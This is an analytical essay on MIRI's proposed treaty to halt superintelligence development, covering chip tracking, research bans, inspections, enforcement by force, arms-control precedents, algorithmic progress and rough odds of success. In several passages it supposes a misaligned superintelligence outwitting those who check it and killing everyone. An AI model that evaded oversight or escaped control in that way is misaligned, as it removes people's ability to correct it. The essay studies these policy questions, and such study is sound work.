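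Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100s, move it into a declared facility and register it. The largest data centers are easy to find because they use so much power. One H100 uses about as much as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, another part of the book's supplement, considers whether a government could hide a data center inside a mountain. The generators in the Cheyenne Mountain military complex could probably run about 10,000 advanced chips, but a long training run there would burn roughly a tanker truck of diesel a day, and people would notice the deliveries.

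Scher and colleagues are much less sure about small clusters, though small clusters also take longer to do anything forbidden.

| Hidden cluster (number of H100s) | How hard it is to find | Time to reach the 10²⁴ ban |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | About 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Hard | 117 days |
| 16 | Hard | 2 years |

Clusters of 100 to 1,000 chips are the most worrying, because they might break the rule before inspectors find them. Breaking the rule would not by itself produce a superintelligence, since Scher and colleagues set the ban below the level they considered dangerous with 2025 methods. But 120 days also seems optimistic, because their timetable allows two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

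Sales records would help, but they have gaps. The same team estimates that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The Chinese government could help find them if it joined the treaty sincerely, but if it wanted a secret project, it would already have chips that official sales records don't link to it.

New chips would be easier to track. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, an August 2025 talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories produce all of the main processors for AI chips. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that even an advanced country would need more than a decade to copy this supply chain, although China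 already makes some notable AI chips.

Inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing. When developers train a large model, groups of chips constantly exchange updates, whereas chips that answer users' questions communicate much less. Inspectors could connect the groups with slow cables, so that the chips could run a finished model but could not efficiently train a large one. They could also repeat a sample of the declared work on other machines and compare the results. Ideally, chips would report their own activity, but current ones are not secure enough against a government that owns them. Scher and colleagues think a secure design is two to five years away. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site, and owners would have to switch off any chips inspectors could not check.

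### Policing research

The agreement also restricts research, because limits on computing power would soon become ineffective if researchers kept finding ways to do more with less of it. The technical body would classify work on better general training methods, on training spread across many sites and on better AI chips as either controlled or banned. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research.

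The US has restricted knowledge before. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen discovers it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that violates the right to free speech.

To enforce the research ban, governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to make this plausible. But a new approach to AI might need only a handful of people and ordinary computers. In the talk, Scher called the verification plan "a kitchen sink approach" and was not sure it would work.

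### Cheating and enforcement

The US and China would each keep monitoring the other with their own satellites and intelligence agencies, and the technical body would share everything it learned with both. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum abroad. Any member could also ask for a *challenge inspection*, a visit at short notice to a suspicious site, and the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. But under the rule Scher and colleagues wrote, the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so either the US or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would arouse suspicion, but the other country would still not know what was at the site.

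A country that broke the rules would normally face sanctions, asset restrictions or visa bans first. If those failed or there was no time for them, any member could take "protective actions," which range from cyberattacks to seizing chips and bombing data centers. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The same rules would apply to countries that never joined. A member could leave with a year's notice, but only after giving up or disabling its larger clusters.

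In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, also in the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares defend using force even at the risk of war, as Yudkowsky had done in TIME.

### Technically sufficient, but not politically possible yet

Scher and colleagues believe that the agreement would be "technically sufficient" to prevent superintelligence if governments implemented it today. They also say that the political will to do so does not exist, which is a reason to think the overall odds of success are low. They repeated both claims in the same words when they republished the agreement in conference proceedings in July 2026.

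Whether the agreement would be sufficient depends on when governments adopt it. It would let existing models keep running because, in August 2025, they did not seem capable enough to help much in building a superintelligence. Once a model can do a large part of AI research by itself, inspectors would also have to monitor what people ask it to do, and Scher and colleagues do not know how hard that would be. AI systems had advanced a great deal by July 2026, so the claim that the agreement would be sufficient was safer when they first made it than when they repeated it. They also say in the 2025 version that it is hard to predict how well the agreement would stop secret projects and countries that refuse to join, which makes "sufficient" sound too confident.

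Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI also argue that leaders who expected themselves and their children to die from superintelligence would sincerely join a treaty and help to enforce it. They leave open whether leaders will ever come to expect that. So a treaty will succeed only if leaders become convinced of the danger, they reach an agreement and keep it, and the agreement works. MIRI's case that a treaty is achievable mostly concerns what happens after leaders are convinced.

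### Why convinced leaders might join

The main argument is that nobody wants to die. If a superintelligence would kill the people who built it along with everyone else, no country could gain by cheating. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that North Korea broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has never used them on its enemies, because its leaders know that nobody wins a nuclear war. But North Korea did build the weapons, so the example also counts against a treaty. A country can own nuclear weapons for decades without using them, whereas MIRI expects a superintelligence to be fatal as soon as somebody builds one. Leaders would therefore have to fear building a superintelligence as much as they now fear using nuclear weapons.

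Leaders might also need to be nearly certain of the danger, as MIRI is, before the argument from survival persuades them. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to motivate a halt. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a reckless country might go ahead if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. In Grace's game, too, a player who sees only a 10% risk should still build.

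A few unconvinced countries need not ruin the plan. If the leaders of six major powers, including the US, China and Russia, made clear that they would treat any attempt to build a superintelligence as a threat to their own lives, a leader who disagreed would probably not risk it. Because the chip supply chain is concentrated, a country outside the agreement could not easily buy or make the chips. Only members could own large clusters, which gives even a skeptical government a reason to join. But these points don't help if the unconvinced country is the United States or China.

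In *The Coalition*, MIRI also argues that a serious enough threat can unite enemies. It compares superintelligence to Nazi Germany, which led the Western Allies to join forces with the Soviet Union even though Churchill was a lifelong opponent of communism. More recently, the US and Iran fought on the same side in Iraq, and Turkey fought the same enemy as Kurdish forces it considered terrorists.

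These cases show that governments can put a grievance aside, but in each one the partners were fighting a common enemy that was already at war. None of them had to give up its most promising technology or let a rival inspect its laboratories. The wartime alliance with the Soviet Union also broke down within a few years of victory, while a halt might have to last for decades.

Bourgon offered another comparison in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about the aftermath of a nuclear attack on the United States, and was depressed for two weeks. Bourgon gives the film much of the credit for Reagan's later talks with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. The United States and the Soviet Union had no common enemy apart from the weapons themselves, so the story fits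 AI better than the war against Germany does. But it is about only one leader, and both countries kept thousands of warheads afterward.

### How well earlier treaties worked

Scher and colleagues draw on all of the treaties below, among others. The treaties differ greatly in what they asked countries to give up.

| Treaty | What it restricted | How members checked | Who cheated or left |
|---|---|---|---|
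| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | The spread of nuclear weapons to more countries | International inspectors, cameras and seals, now at over 700 declared facilities | India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons. North Korea left and built them. Iran hid some of its uranium enrichment. |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | All biological weapons | No inspections | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program. |
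| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | Most US and Soviet missiles with ranges between battlefield and intercontinental | Inspections for 13 years, including checks on vehicles leaving former missile factories | The US left in 2019, accusing Russia of violations. Russia abandoned the limits in 2025. |
| START I (1991) | US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, to 6,000 deployed warheads each | Hundreds of on-site inspections and shared data from missile tests | Nobody left, and it expired in 2009. |
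| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | All chemical weapons | Inspections of 97 declared production facilities, most of which members have destroyed | Syria used chemical weapons after joining. |

These treaties are good evidence that rivals can inspect each other. American and Soviet officials let each other into some of their most sensitive military sites, and the International Atomic Energy Agency runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities worldwide. The Soviet biological weapons program shows that a government may break a ban that has no inspections if it still thinks its rival might build the banned weapons.

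Past arms control treaties are weaker evidence that the leading powers would give up something they consider decisive. START I left both sides with thousands of warheads, and the NPT allowed the five countries that already had nuclear weapons to keep them. The Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to what MIRI wants because it banned a whole class of weapon for everyone, but chemical weapons, unlike advanced AI, offered no prospect of great wealth.

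Cheating also matters more for AI than for nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons spread to several more countries without ending the world, but Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. The NPT's record would count as a failure by that measure, although the treaty probably prevented some countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

The Montreal Protocol, which banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, did take on a commercial industry. Scher said in the talk that the market for those chemicals was worth about $10 billion at the time, whereas Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion in August 2025. Comparing a market with the value of a company's shares exaggerates the difference, and Scher's own rough estimate was that the AI industry is about 30 times larger. Scher used the precedents only to show that the proposal is not "totally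 crazy," which the record supports, and did not claim that it would be easy.

### Is AI harder to monitor than nuclear weapons?

Bourgon thinks AI hardware may be easier to control than nuclear hardware. Uranium is "just rocks in the ground," and centrifuges are not that complicated, while only one company makes the machines that print advanced chips. Anthony Aguirre's essay Keep the Future Human adds that manufacturers can build security locks into chips, as they already do in cellphones, which can't be done with uranium.

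This is a good answer for the largest data centers, but data centers hold more secrets than reactors do. A Chinese inspector checking an American intelligence agency's computers might be looking at the machines the agency uses to spy on China. The draft allows less intrusive checks at such places, and Scher and colleagues admit that members might consider the exceptions unfair. A government would also be most likely to hide a forbidden project at a military or intelligence site.

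Researchers outside the debate over MIRI's views also take verification seriously. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) presents it as a way to reduce the risk of an AI arms race. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that governments may refuse to limit their own AI if they can't trust their rivals to do the same. It covers problems as specific as finding hidden back doors in chips and protecting whistleblowers from their own governments. But it also notes that researchers have proposed many checks without making clear how to combine them to cover each other's weaknesses.

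Monitoring computers and models is easier than detecting research into better methods, and it has also received more attention. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how to locate computers, how to confirm that nobody is using them for a large training run, and how to check that tests of a model are genuine. None of these checks would reveal a few researchers working out a better method on paper.

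### Will governments believe the danger?

Bourgon acknowledges that campaigners against nuclear weapons had one advantage. The world learned about the weapons when they destroyed two cities, so nobody had to argue that they were dangerous. With AI, leaders would have to act on arguments and on the behavior of weaker systems.

MIRI replies that political support for a policy often appears suddenly. A frightening near miss, growing public pressure or better-informed officials could each produce it. Bourgon is encouraged by conversations in Washington, where many policymakers say it sounds crazy that the companies plan to race one another while relying on AI to solve the safety problems. That shows the argument is easy to grasp, but governments would still have to believe it firmly enough to give up an economic and military lead.

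MIRI doesn't expect the US and China to adopt the whole agreement at once. In MIRI's first stage, they would promise not to use AI to attack infrastructure such as power grids and would begin tracking chips at home. They would then open secure lines of communication and warn each other about large training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. Bourgon suggests starting with an agreement not to make models with dangerous hacking skills publicly downloadable, because each country could easily see whether the other's companies were complying. The two governments have already agreed to keep AI out of decisions about launching nuclear weapons.

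Starting small makes agreement more likely, but it takes time. START I followed nine years of intermittent negotiations between countries that already agreed about what a nuclear weapon could do. Bourgon doubts that governments have 10 or 20 years to build up to an AI treaty. So although the gradual path is a good answer to the objection that governments would never jump straight to a halt, it does little to answer the objection that they would act too late.

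### Can a treaty bear the weight?

Some critics accept the danger for the sake of argument but still think a treaty is the wrong tool. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, by a reader with a background in social science and national security, compares the proposal to warning of a drug war on your street and then asking the homeowners' association to condemn violence. The reviewer cites the Kellogg–Briand Pact, which outlawed war in the 1920s but did not prevent it. The reviewer thinks the Baruch Plan of 1946 is a better comparison. It called for a United Nations commission to supervise all nuclear projects so that nobody could build a bomb, after which the US would destroy its own arsenal. The plan failed in circumstances the reviewer considers much more favorable than today's.

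The comparison with Kellogg–Briand is unfair because the draft agreement, unlike the pact, includes inspectors, sanctions and military force. The comparison with the Baruch Plan is harder to answer because that plan did include supervision. One difference is that the US would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place, while under the AI agreement both powers would stop at the same time. But the leader would still give up more by stopping, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's lead among the drawbacks of their proposal.

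Enforcement is the more serious weakness. The draft's examples of force include the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in 2025. None of the targets had nuclear weapons. North Korea, which has them, has kept its program despite years of sanctions. An American strike on a Chinese data center, or a Chinese strike on an American one, could start a nuclear war. Force would therefore be a much weaker deterrent against the United States and China, the two countries most able to build a superintelligence, than against the countries least able to build one.

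Scher and colleagues mention some options that would rely less on force. The US and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chips, or they could make new chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licenses. They could also put the most important data centers in a third country, which could seize them if either side left the treaty. These ideas address the problem directly, but the draft doesn't require any of them and relies instead on both countries' leaders continuing to believe that cheating would kill them.

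### The dangers of monitoring itself

A government that knows where every large cluster is, reads the code for medium-sized projects and tracks AI researchers could misuse those powers. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but argue that the alternative is worse, because if a company managed to align a superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it, and they might become impossible to remove. Scher and colleagues also suggest limiting the new powers by law, sharing control among several countries and making the system more open to scrutiny.

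The comparison is hard to reconcile with the rest of MIRI's case, because MIRI thinks a company is very unlikely to align a superintelligence. On that view, the main alternative to an intrusive treaty is extinction, and permanent rule by a small group is a remote possibility. The treaty is still preferable, but only to someone who already accepts MIRI's estimate of the danger. Someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely or manageable would gain very little from accepting the surveillance.

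Bourgon does not want to live in a police state either, and hopes that social pressure could do much of the enforcement, as it has with editing the genes of human embryos. Tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this, but anyone who tries can lose their funding and reputation. A similar taboo could discourage most AI researchers without surveillance, but it would not stop a government that hid and protected the researchers it needed.

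The surveillance might also have to extend to home computers, because smaller and smaller groups of chips would become dangerous if AI methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. They rely on the ban on research to prevent this, although they consider that ban one of the hardest parts of the agreement to verify.

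## The treaty held to the demands made of alignment

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets a harsh test for a treaty as well as for alignment research. If a single superintelligence would kill everyone, a treaty that stops 99 secret projects still fails if the hundredth succeeds. Scher and colleagues accept this, writing that a breakout, meaning an attempt to build a superintelligence before anyone can intervene, "cannot be allowed to happen even once."

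The first of MIRI's eight demands, that a plan has to work on the first attempt that matters, also applies to a treaty. It is stricter for the treaty in one respect, because inspectors would have to succeed every year for as long as the halt lasted, whereas an aligned AI that ended the danger from other AIs would have to work only once.

### Which failures people could correct

The treaty's main advantage is that most breaches would not be fatal. Anyone building a superintelligence in secret would have to collect chips, recruit researchers and train models far above the legal limit, and inspectors could catch them at any stage. If there were four stages, and inspectors had an independent 30% chance of detecting a project at each, they would catch about three projects in four. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a government that can hide chips on a military base can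 hide researchers there too. But people could shut down a project they found and then tighten the rules, whereas MIRI expects no second try after a misaligned superintelligence gets loose.

But the second chance disappears earlier than the book's title suggests. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could do much of the research needed to build a deadly successor. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. The weights of the best downloadable models take up about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Governments could therefore respond to a breach fairly easily while the cheater was still gathering chips, but only with great difficulty once a dangerous model existed.

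Barnett rates 15 ways of losing control by how easily people could reverse them. A government that refuses inspections can change its mind, and AI companies can lose their political influence. But better algorithms and dangerous models are almost impossible to take back. This supports MIRI's view that political failures are easier to recover from than technical ones, but a treaty can fail in both ways.

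Governments might also pass the point of no return without knowing it. Barnett admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a model could start a chain of ever more dangerous successors. MIRI makes nearly the same complaint about testing AI systems for alignment. Barnett's answer is to act early and keep well away from the danger. Governments that want a halt can do this, but a developer whose goal is to build a superintelligence cannot.

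### Opponents, rehearsals and deadlines

MIRI also demands that a plan withstand intelligent opponents who look for gaps. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers three: a government with a secret project, an established AI company, and academics with few resources but strong convictions. Inspectors can be as clever as any of these opponents and can encourage their accomplices to report them. For example, the US financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A misaligned superintelligence, however, would be smarter than everyone checking it. The treaty therefore has an advantage over alignment on this demand, though the advantage would shrink if cheaters had better AI than the inspectors.

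A treaty is also easier to test. Nobody can test an alignment method on a superintelligence without building one, but a government could deliberately hide a few hundred chips and see whether inspectors found them. Scher and colleagues propose introducing the rules in stages and holding a review at least every three years, which could expose many mistakes before they did much harm.

The rehearsals would not test the hardest case, a great power that has decided to cheat. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection that the host has no right to refuse, but Scher notes that none ever has. A year in which inspectors find nothing is also weak evidence of compliance. Suppose officials think a rival is equally likely to be honest or to have a secret project, and inspectors have a 30% chance of finding such a project in any one year. If they find nothing that year,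 the officials' confidence that the rival is honest should rise only from 50% to 59%. MIRI distrusts an AI that passes its tests for the same reason.

Both routes have the same deadline. A frightening event could speed up diplomacy in a way it could not speed up research. But waiting makes a treaty harder to enforce, while it at least gives alignment researchers newer systems to study.

### Why a fixed limit gets weaker

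MIRI demands that an alignment method keep working as AI improves. A treaty that limits computing power would struggle to meet a similar demand, even if nobody broke the limit. As algorithms and training data get better, a limit that rules out dangerous models today will eventually allow them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a model that took 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022. At a threefold improvement in efficiency each year, the same model would take only about 1,000 in 2024. If the trend continued, developers could train it by the end of 2027 on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored.

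Estimates of the rate vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three sources that put the time for the required computing power to halve at six to eight months, or roughly a three- to fourfold improvement a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times a year using models from 2023 to 2025, depending on how it averages the data. It forecast about 20 times for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200. A researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, guesses 10 times a year in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, and calls the evidence shoddy. Many developers don't publish how much computing power they use, and tests of ability become too easy within a few years.

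The highest figures may exaggerate the threat to a treaty. MIRI's analysis measures how quickly developers catch up with abilities that some model already has. Epoch AI points out that one way to catch up cheaply is to train a small model on the output of a larger one. During a halt, nobody could legally train a larger model to learn from, so this method would help people copy existing systems more than surpass them.

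### Slowing the research

The draft treaty would restrict research as well as computing power. Barnett thinks governments would need at least some research restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months. Scher guesses that if the research were illegal and stigmatized, effort on it would fall to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative.

The table shows why it matters so much. It starts with a model that takes 10,000 H100s to train and gives the time until 16 H100s could train it in the same number of days. The last column assumes that a tenth of the effort produces progress at a tenth of the speed.

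| Yearly improvement before the halt | Time until 16 chips are enough, research unrestricted | Time until 16 chips are enough, research effort cut to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.9 years | 59 years |
| 10 times | 2.8 years | 28 years |
| 20 times | 2.1 years | 21 years |
| 60 times | 1.6 years | 16 years |

Without research restrictions, the limit would fail within six years on any of these estimates. With them, it might last for decades, although only the lowest estimate gives more than 30 years. The last column assumes a tenth of the progress, but the few people who carried on might achieve more by choosing the most promising ideas, or less because they would have to work without large computers.

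Researchers disagree about how much the lack of large computers would slow their work. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations behind two leading models and estimates how much computing power each took to develop. About half would have been possible on eight or fewer H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

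But half of the innovations need not account for half of the progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains to two changes, both of which help more as models get larger. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of data. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team from the University of Chicago likewise reports that the largest past advances took a great deal of computing power to develop and confirm. These findings are encouraging for a treaty because they suggest that a cap on computing power would itself slow the most important research. But the first finding depends on a bold extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the largest experiments were about 100,000 times smaller than the models whose efficiency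 they were meant to explain.

An average rate also hides sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary operations by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The treaty's technical body could lower its limits in response to a gradual trend, but it might get no warning of a jump. An approach that didn't rely on large numbers of chips would be worse, and Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement might fail if someone found one. MIRI fears the same kind of jump when it argues that several safeguards on an AI could fail at once.

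Automation may be the greatest threat to the research ban, which relies on only a few people being able to push the field forward. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and possibly all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Governments can interview and track people, but they can't do that with a program that anyone can copy and run on a few chips. Monitoring an AI closely would raise fewer legal and moral concerns than monitoring a person, but inspectors could do it only at sites they know about.

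### When the time to respond runs out

Growing stocks of chips would make a halt harder to maintain even if algorithms did not improve. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of which starts six months behind. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months in the model. After two years of the pause, a secret program could catch up in less than six months, leaving the other side much less time to discover it and respond.

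Each country then has to spend more on monitoring to deter the other. In Gan's main example, after about 19 months that spending exceeds what a country gains from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day. Gan applies the model to a plan from the AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040. Even 32 months is about half as long as that pause, and MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades.

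These numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes governments still see an advantage in getting ahead. Leaders who expected any superintelligence to kill them would see much less of one. Governments could also stop the stock of chips from growing, but MIRI's draft lets factories keep making them. Scher and colleagues considered eliminating AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a cheater might need a decade or more to start again. They decided the extra safety wasn't clearly worth the loss, because they think inspectors can keep track of chips. Gan's model suggests that this choice makes the halt easier to accept at first but harder to maintain.

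### What a halt has to lead to

A halt postpones the first attempt to build a superintelligence without making that attempt any safer. Yudkowsky raised this objection himself in 2021. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only after alignment researchers had spent years solving related problems, experts agreed that their methods worked, and an internationally monitored project was ready to proceed carefully. The new system would still have to work the first time, and the people in charge would still have to tell a sound proposal from a bad one. A treaty gives people more time to meet both demands.

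MIRI's leaders don't expect today's researchers to solve alignment just by working for longer, so they put their main hope in human cognitive enhancement. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment researchers to alchemists, who mistook promising ideas about making gold for knowledge of how to make it. Most sciences survive such mistakes because experiments eventually expose them. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein in intelligence would notice their own wishful thinking and expect an idea to work only when it does. These people would also have ordinary human emotions and motives, which an AI would not.

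The supplement gives no timetable beyond "years or decades." In the forum discussion *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, someone whose company works on gene editing estimated that the technology to create extremely intelligent children was five to eight years away. The main obstacle was finding a reliable way to turn an edited stem cell into an embryo, and one project that might solve it lacked $4 million for tests on primates. The children would then need at least 20 years to grow up and learn the field, so the whole plan would take about 30 years if the first part went well. Enhancing adults would be quicker, but nobody in the discussion described a proven method. Another participant accepted that dramatic enhancement was possible but could barely see a route to a ban, let alone one that held off reckless developers for 10 or 20 years.

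Yudkowsky and Soares call it "very uncertain" whether the enhancement plan would work, and they also recommend pursuing several other approaches. They demand much stronger support from anyone who proposes to build a superintelligence. The difference is mostly fair, because a failed enhancement program leaves everyone alive, provided the halt is still in force. But the plan hopes to hand the problem to somebody smarter, which is the same kind of hope they reject in AI companies' plans. It is more plausible for people than for AIs only because enhanced people would probably share our motives.

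*The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) considers plans to breed people with IQs of 300 or more and argues that making such a population safe could be harder than making AI safe. Yudkowsky and Soares have a more modest proposal, which is to raise intelligence slowly, start with visibly kind people, and put them in institutions with good incentives. They accept that a group entrusted with building a superintelligence might still try to seize power.

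In the discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Steven Byrnes objected that more geniuses would also speed up dangerous AI. Byrnes pointed out that today's geniuses mostly don't work on alignment and have probably done more to advance unsafe AI than alignment. The simplest prediction is that a world with more of them would reach the same disaster sooner. Byrnes considered whether the new geniuses might be intelligent enough to see the danger, but didn't find that intelligence was closely correlated with good judgment about AI. A few thousand geniuses also wouldn't take over the important decisions, since millions of people are already smarter than the politicians and executives who make them. Choosing embryos for character as well as intelligence might help, but the science doesn't exist yet. Even if it did, parents would have no particular reason to choose the traits that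 make someone careful about AI.

*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), an essay by someone who works on enhancement, argues that extra intelligence would help safety more. People can build a dangerous AI by trial and error, because their failed attempts don't kill them. They can't align a superintelligence that way, so they need to understand the problem in advance, which is where exceptional thinkers are most useful. The argument is reasonable, but it concerns which problem benefits more from intelligence, whereas Byrnes is asking which problem intelligent people will choose to work on.

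A treaty would change that choice by making one of the two careers a crime. Byrnes's objection is therefore weaker against enhancement during a halt than during a race. It still applies during a halt, because inspectors would be least able to find a handful of brilliant people working illegally on a new approach with ordinary computers. If even a few of the enhanced researchers did this, the halt could collapse just as it was about to succeed.

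### The odds of the whole route

The treaty route has at least three steps. Governments have to adopt the treaty, it has to last until people are ready to try building a safe superintelligence, and that attempt has to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adoption has a 5% chance, people need 30 years to get ready, and the halt has a 2% chance of collapsing each year. The halt then has about a 55% chance of lasting long enough (0.98^30 ≈ 0.55). If the attempt afterward has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all three steps is 5% × 55% × 50%, or about 1.4%.

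| Yearly chance of collapse | Chance of lasting 30 years | Chance of success once governments adopt the treaty | Overall odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 37% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 55% | 27% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 21% | 11% | 0.5% |

At a collapse rate of 5% a year, a halt has about one chance in five of reaching the end. At 2% a year, it has even odds of lasting 34 years, close to the 32 years between the signing of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and the American withdrawal. One treaty can't establish a rate, though, and the risk to an AI treaty would probably change over time. It might be high in the first few years, before chips can securely report their own activity, and rise again later as better algorithms accumulate.

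The calculation is slightly too harsh, because a halt that collapsed after 15 years would still have given researchers 15 years. If they had a 10% chance of success after any early collapse, the middle row would rise from 1.4% to 1.6%. Speeding up enhancement would help more. In *New cause area*, an advocate of enhancement who considers a pause the higher priority argues that having a way out of the danger in 40 years instead of 50 would be valuable. At a 2% yearly risk of collapse, that would raise the halt's chance of lasting long enough from 36% to 45%.

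Keeping the halt forever, with no plan to end it, does not avoid the problem. At the same 2% yearly risk, the halt has a 13% chance of lasting a century, and that chance keeps falling afterward. An indefinite halt would need the yearly risk to keep shrinking, but better algorithms and cheaper chips would tend to raise it.

The 50% chance given to the final attempt may be the most generous estimate in the chain. MIRI thinks finding a safe design could take ordinary researchers several generations, so someone who agrees can expect even odds after 30 years only if enhancement works. Without it, they might put the final step at 15%, which would lower the overall odds to 0.4%. The more pessimistic MIRI is about ordinary researchers, the more its treaty depends on enhancement, which its leaders call very uncertain.

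### The same accounting without a halt

Alignment without a halt also needs more than a good idea. Researchers have to find a method that works before anyone builds a superintelligence. The first developer able to build one has to recognize that the method works and use it, even if the delay helps a rival. Then the resulting AI, or the people who control it, have to stop less careful developers from building an unsafe one.

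Suppose the second step has a 50% chance and the third a 60% chance. If researchers have a 5% chance of finding a method in time, the overall odds for alignment without a halt are 1.5%, about the same as the treaty's 1.4%. At 1%, which is closer to MIRI's outlook, the odds are 0.3%. At 40%, which some less pessimistic researchers might accept, they are 12%. Alignment without a halt has better odds than the treaty when the chance of finding a method in time is above about 4.5%.

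That point depends heavily on the chance of adoption. If governments had a 15% chance of adopting the treaty instead of 5%, its overall odds would triple from 1.4% to about 4%, and only someone who gave researchers at least a 14% chance of finding a method in time would rate alignment's odds higher. Making the halt certain to last would raise the treaty's odds only from 1.4% to 2.5%.

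## Whether the treaty is a last resort or the best remaining option

MIRI began campaigning for a treaty only after it had lost most of its hope in alignment research. A critic could therefore argue that MIRI became more confident in a treaty because it had ruled out alignment, even though nothing had made a treaty more likely. On this view, the treaty is a last resort that MIRI now presents as a realistic option.

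### The case for the relabelling charge

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives alignment a 10% chance of success and a treaty 3%, then lowers the figure for alignment to 1% after bad news. The treaty is now the likelier of the two to succeed, but its chance is still 3%. It would be honest to call it the best remaining option, but misleading to start calling it promising.

The failure of one plan for surviving superintelligence doesn't improve the odds of another, because nothing guarantees that any plan will work. A detective who clears three of four suspects has good reason to suspect the fourth, but only because one of them must have committed the crime. Bad news about alignment could help a treaty indirectly by frightening governments into wanting one, but only if they believed it. At first, MIRI's loss of hope was known mainly to people who already followed its work.

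The order of events fits the charge. In December 2020, Soares wrote that MIRI's main research push had largely failed. In his "death with dignity" post of April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even put up much of a fight, so people should aim to die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so every doubling of those odds earns the same credit, however small they are. A project that doubled the chance of survival "from 0% to 0%" would earn one unit. He still had no faith in politics at the time, but less than a year later he called for a worldwide moratorium.

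Bourgon's January 2024 update supports the charge more directly. Bourgon gave two reasons for the new strategy, and one of them concerned alignment alone: MIRI had less hope of anyone finding a technical solution in time. Bourgon also wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us," but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to succeed.

### Why the charge is only half right

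That last sentence is also MIRI's best defence. In it, MIRI ranks the treaty above the alternatives but admits that the treaty will probably fail, so no reader could think it had found a promising plan. Ruling out the alternatives explains a good part of MIRI's change, and MIRI said so openly. The other reason in the update, that the public and policymakers had reacted better than MIRI expected, was real but thin evidence about politics, and it favored the treaty.

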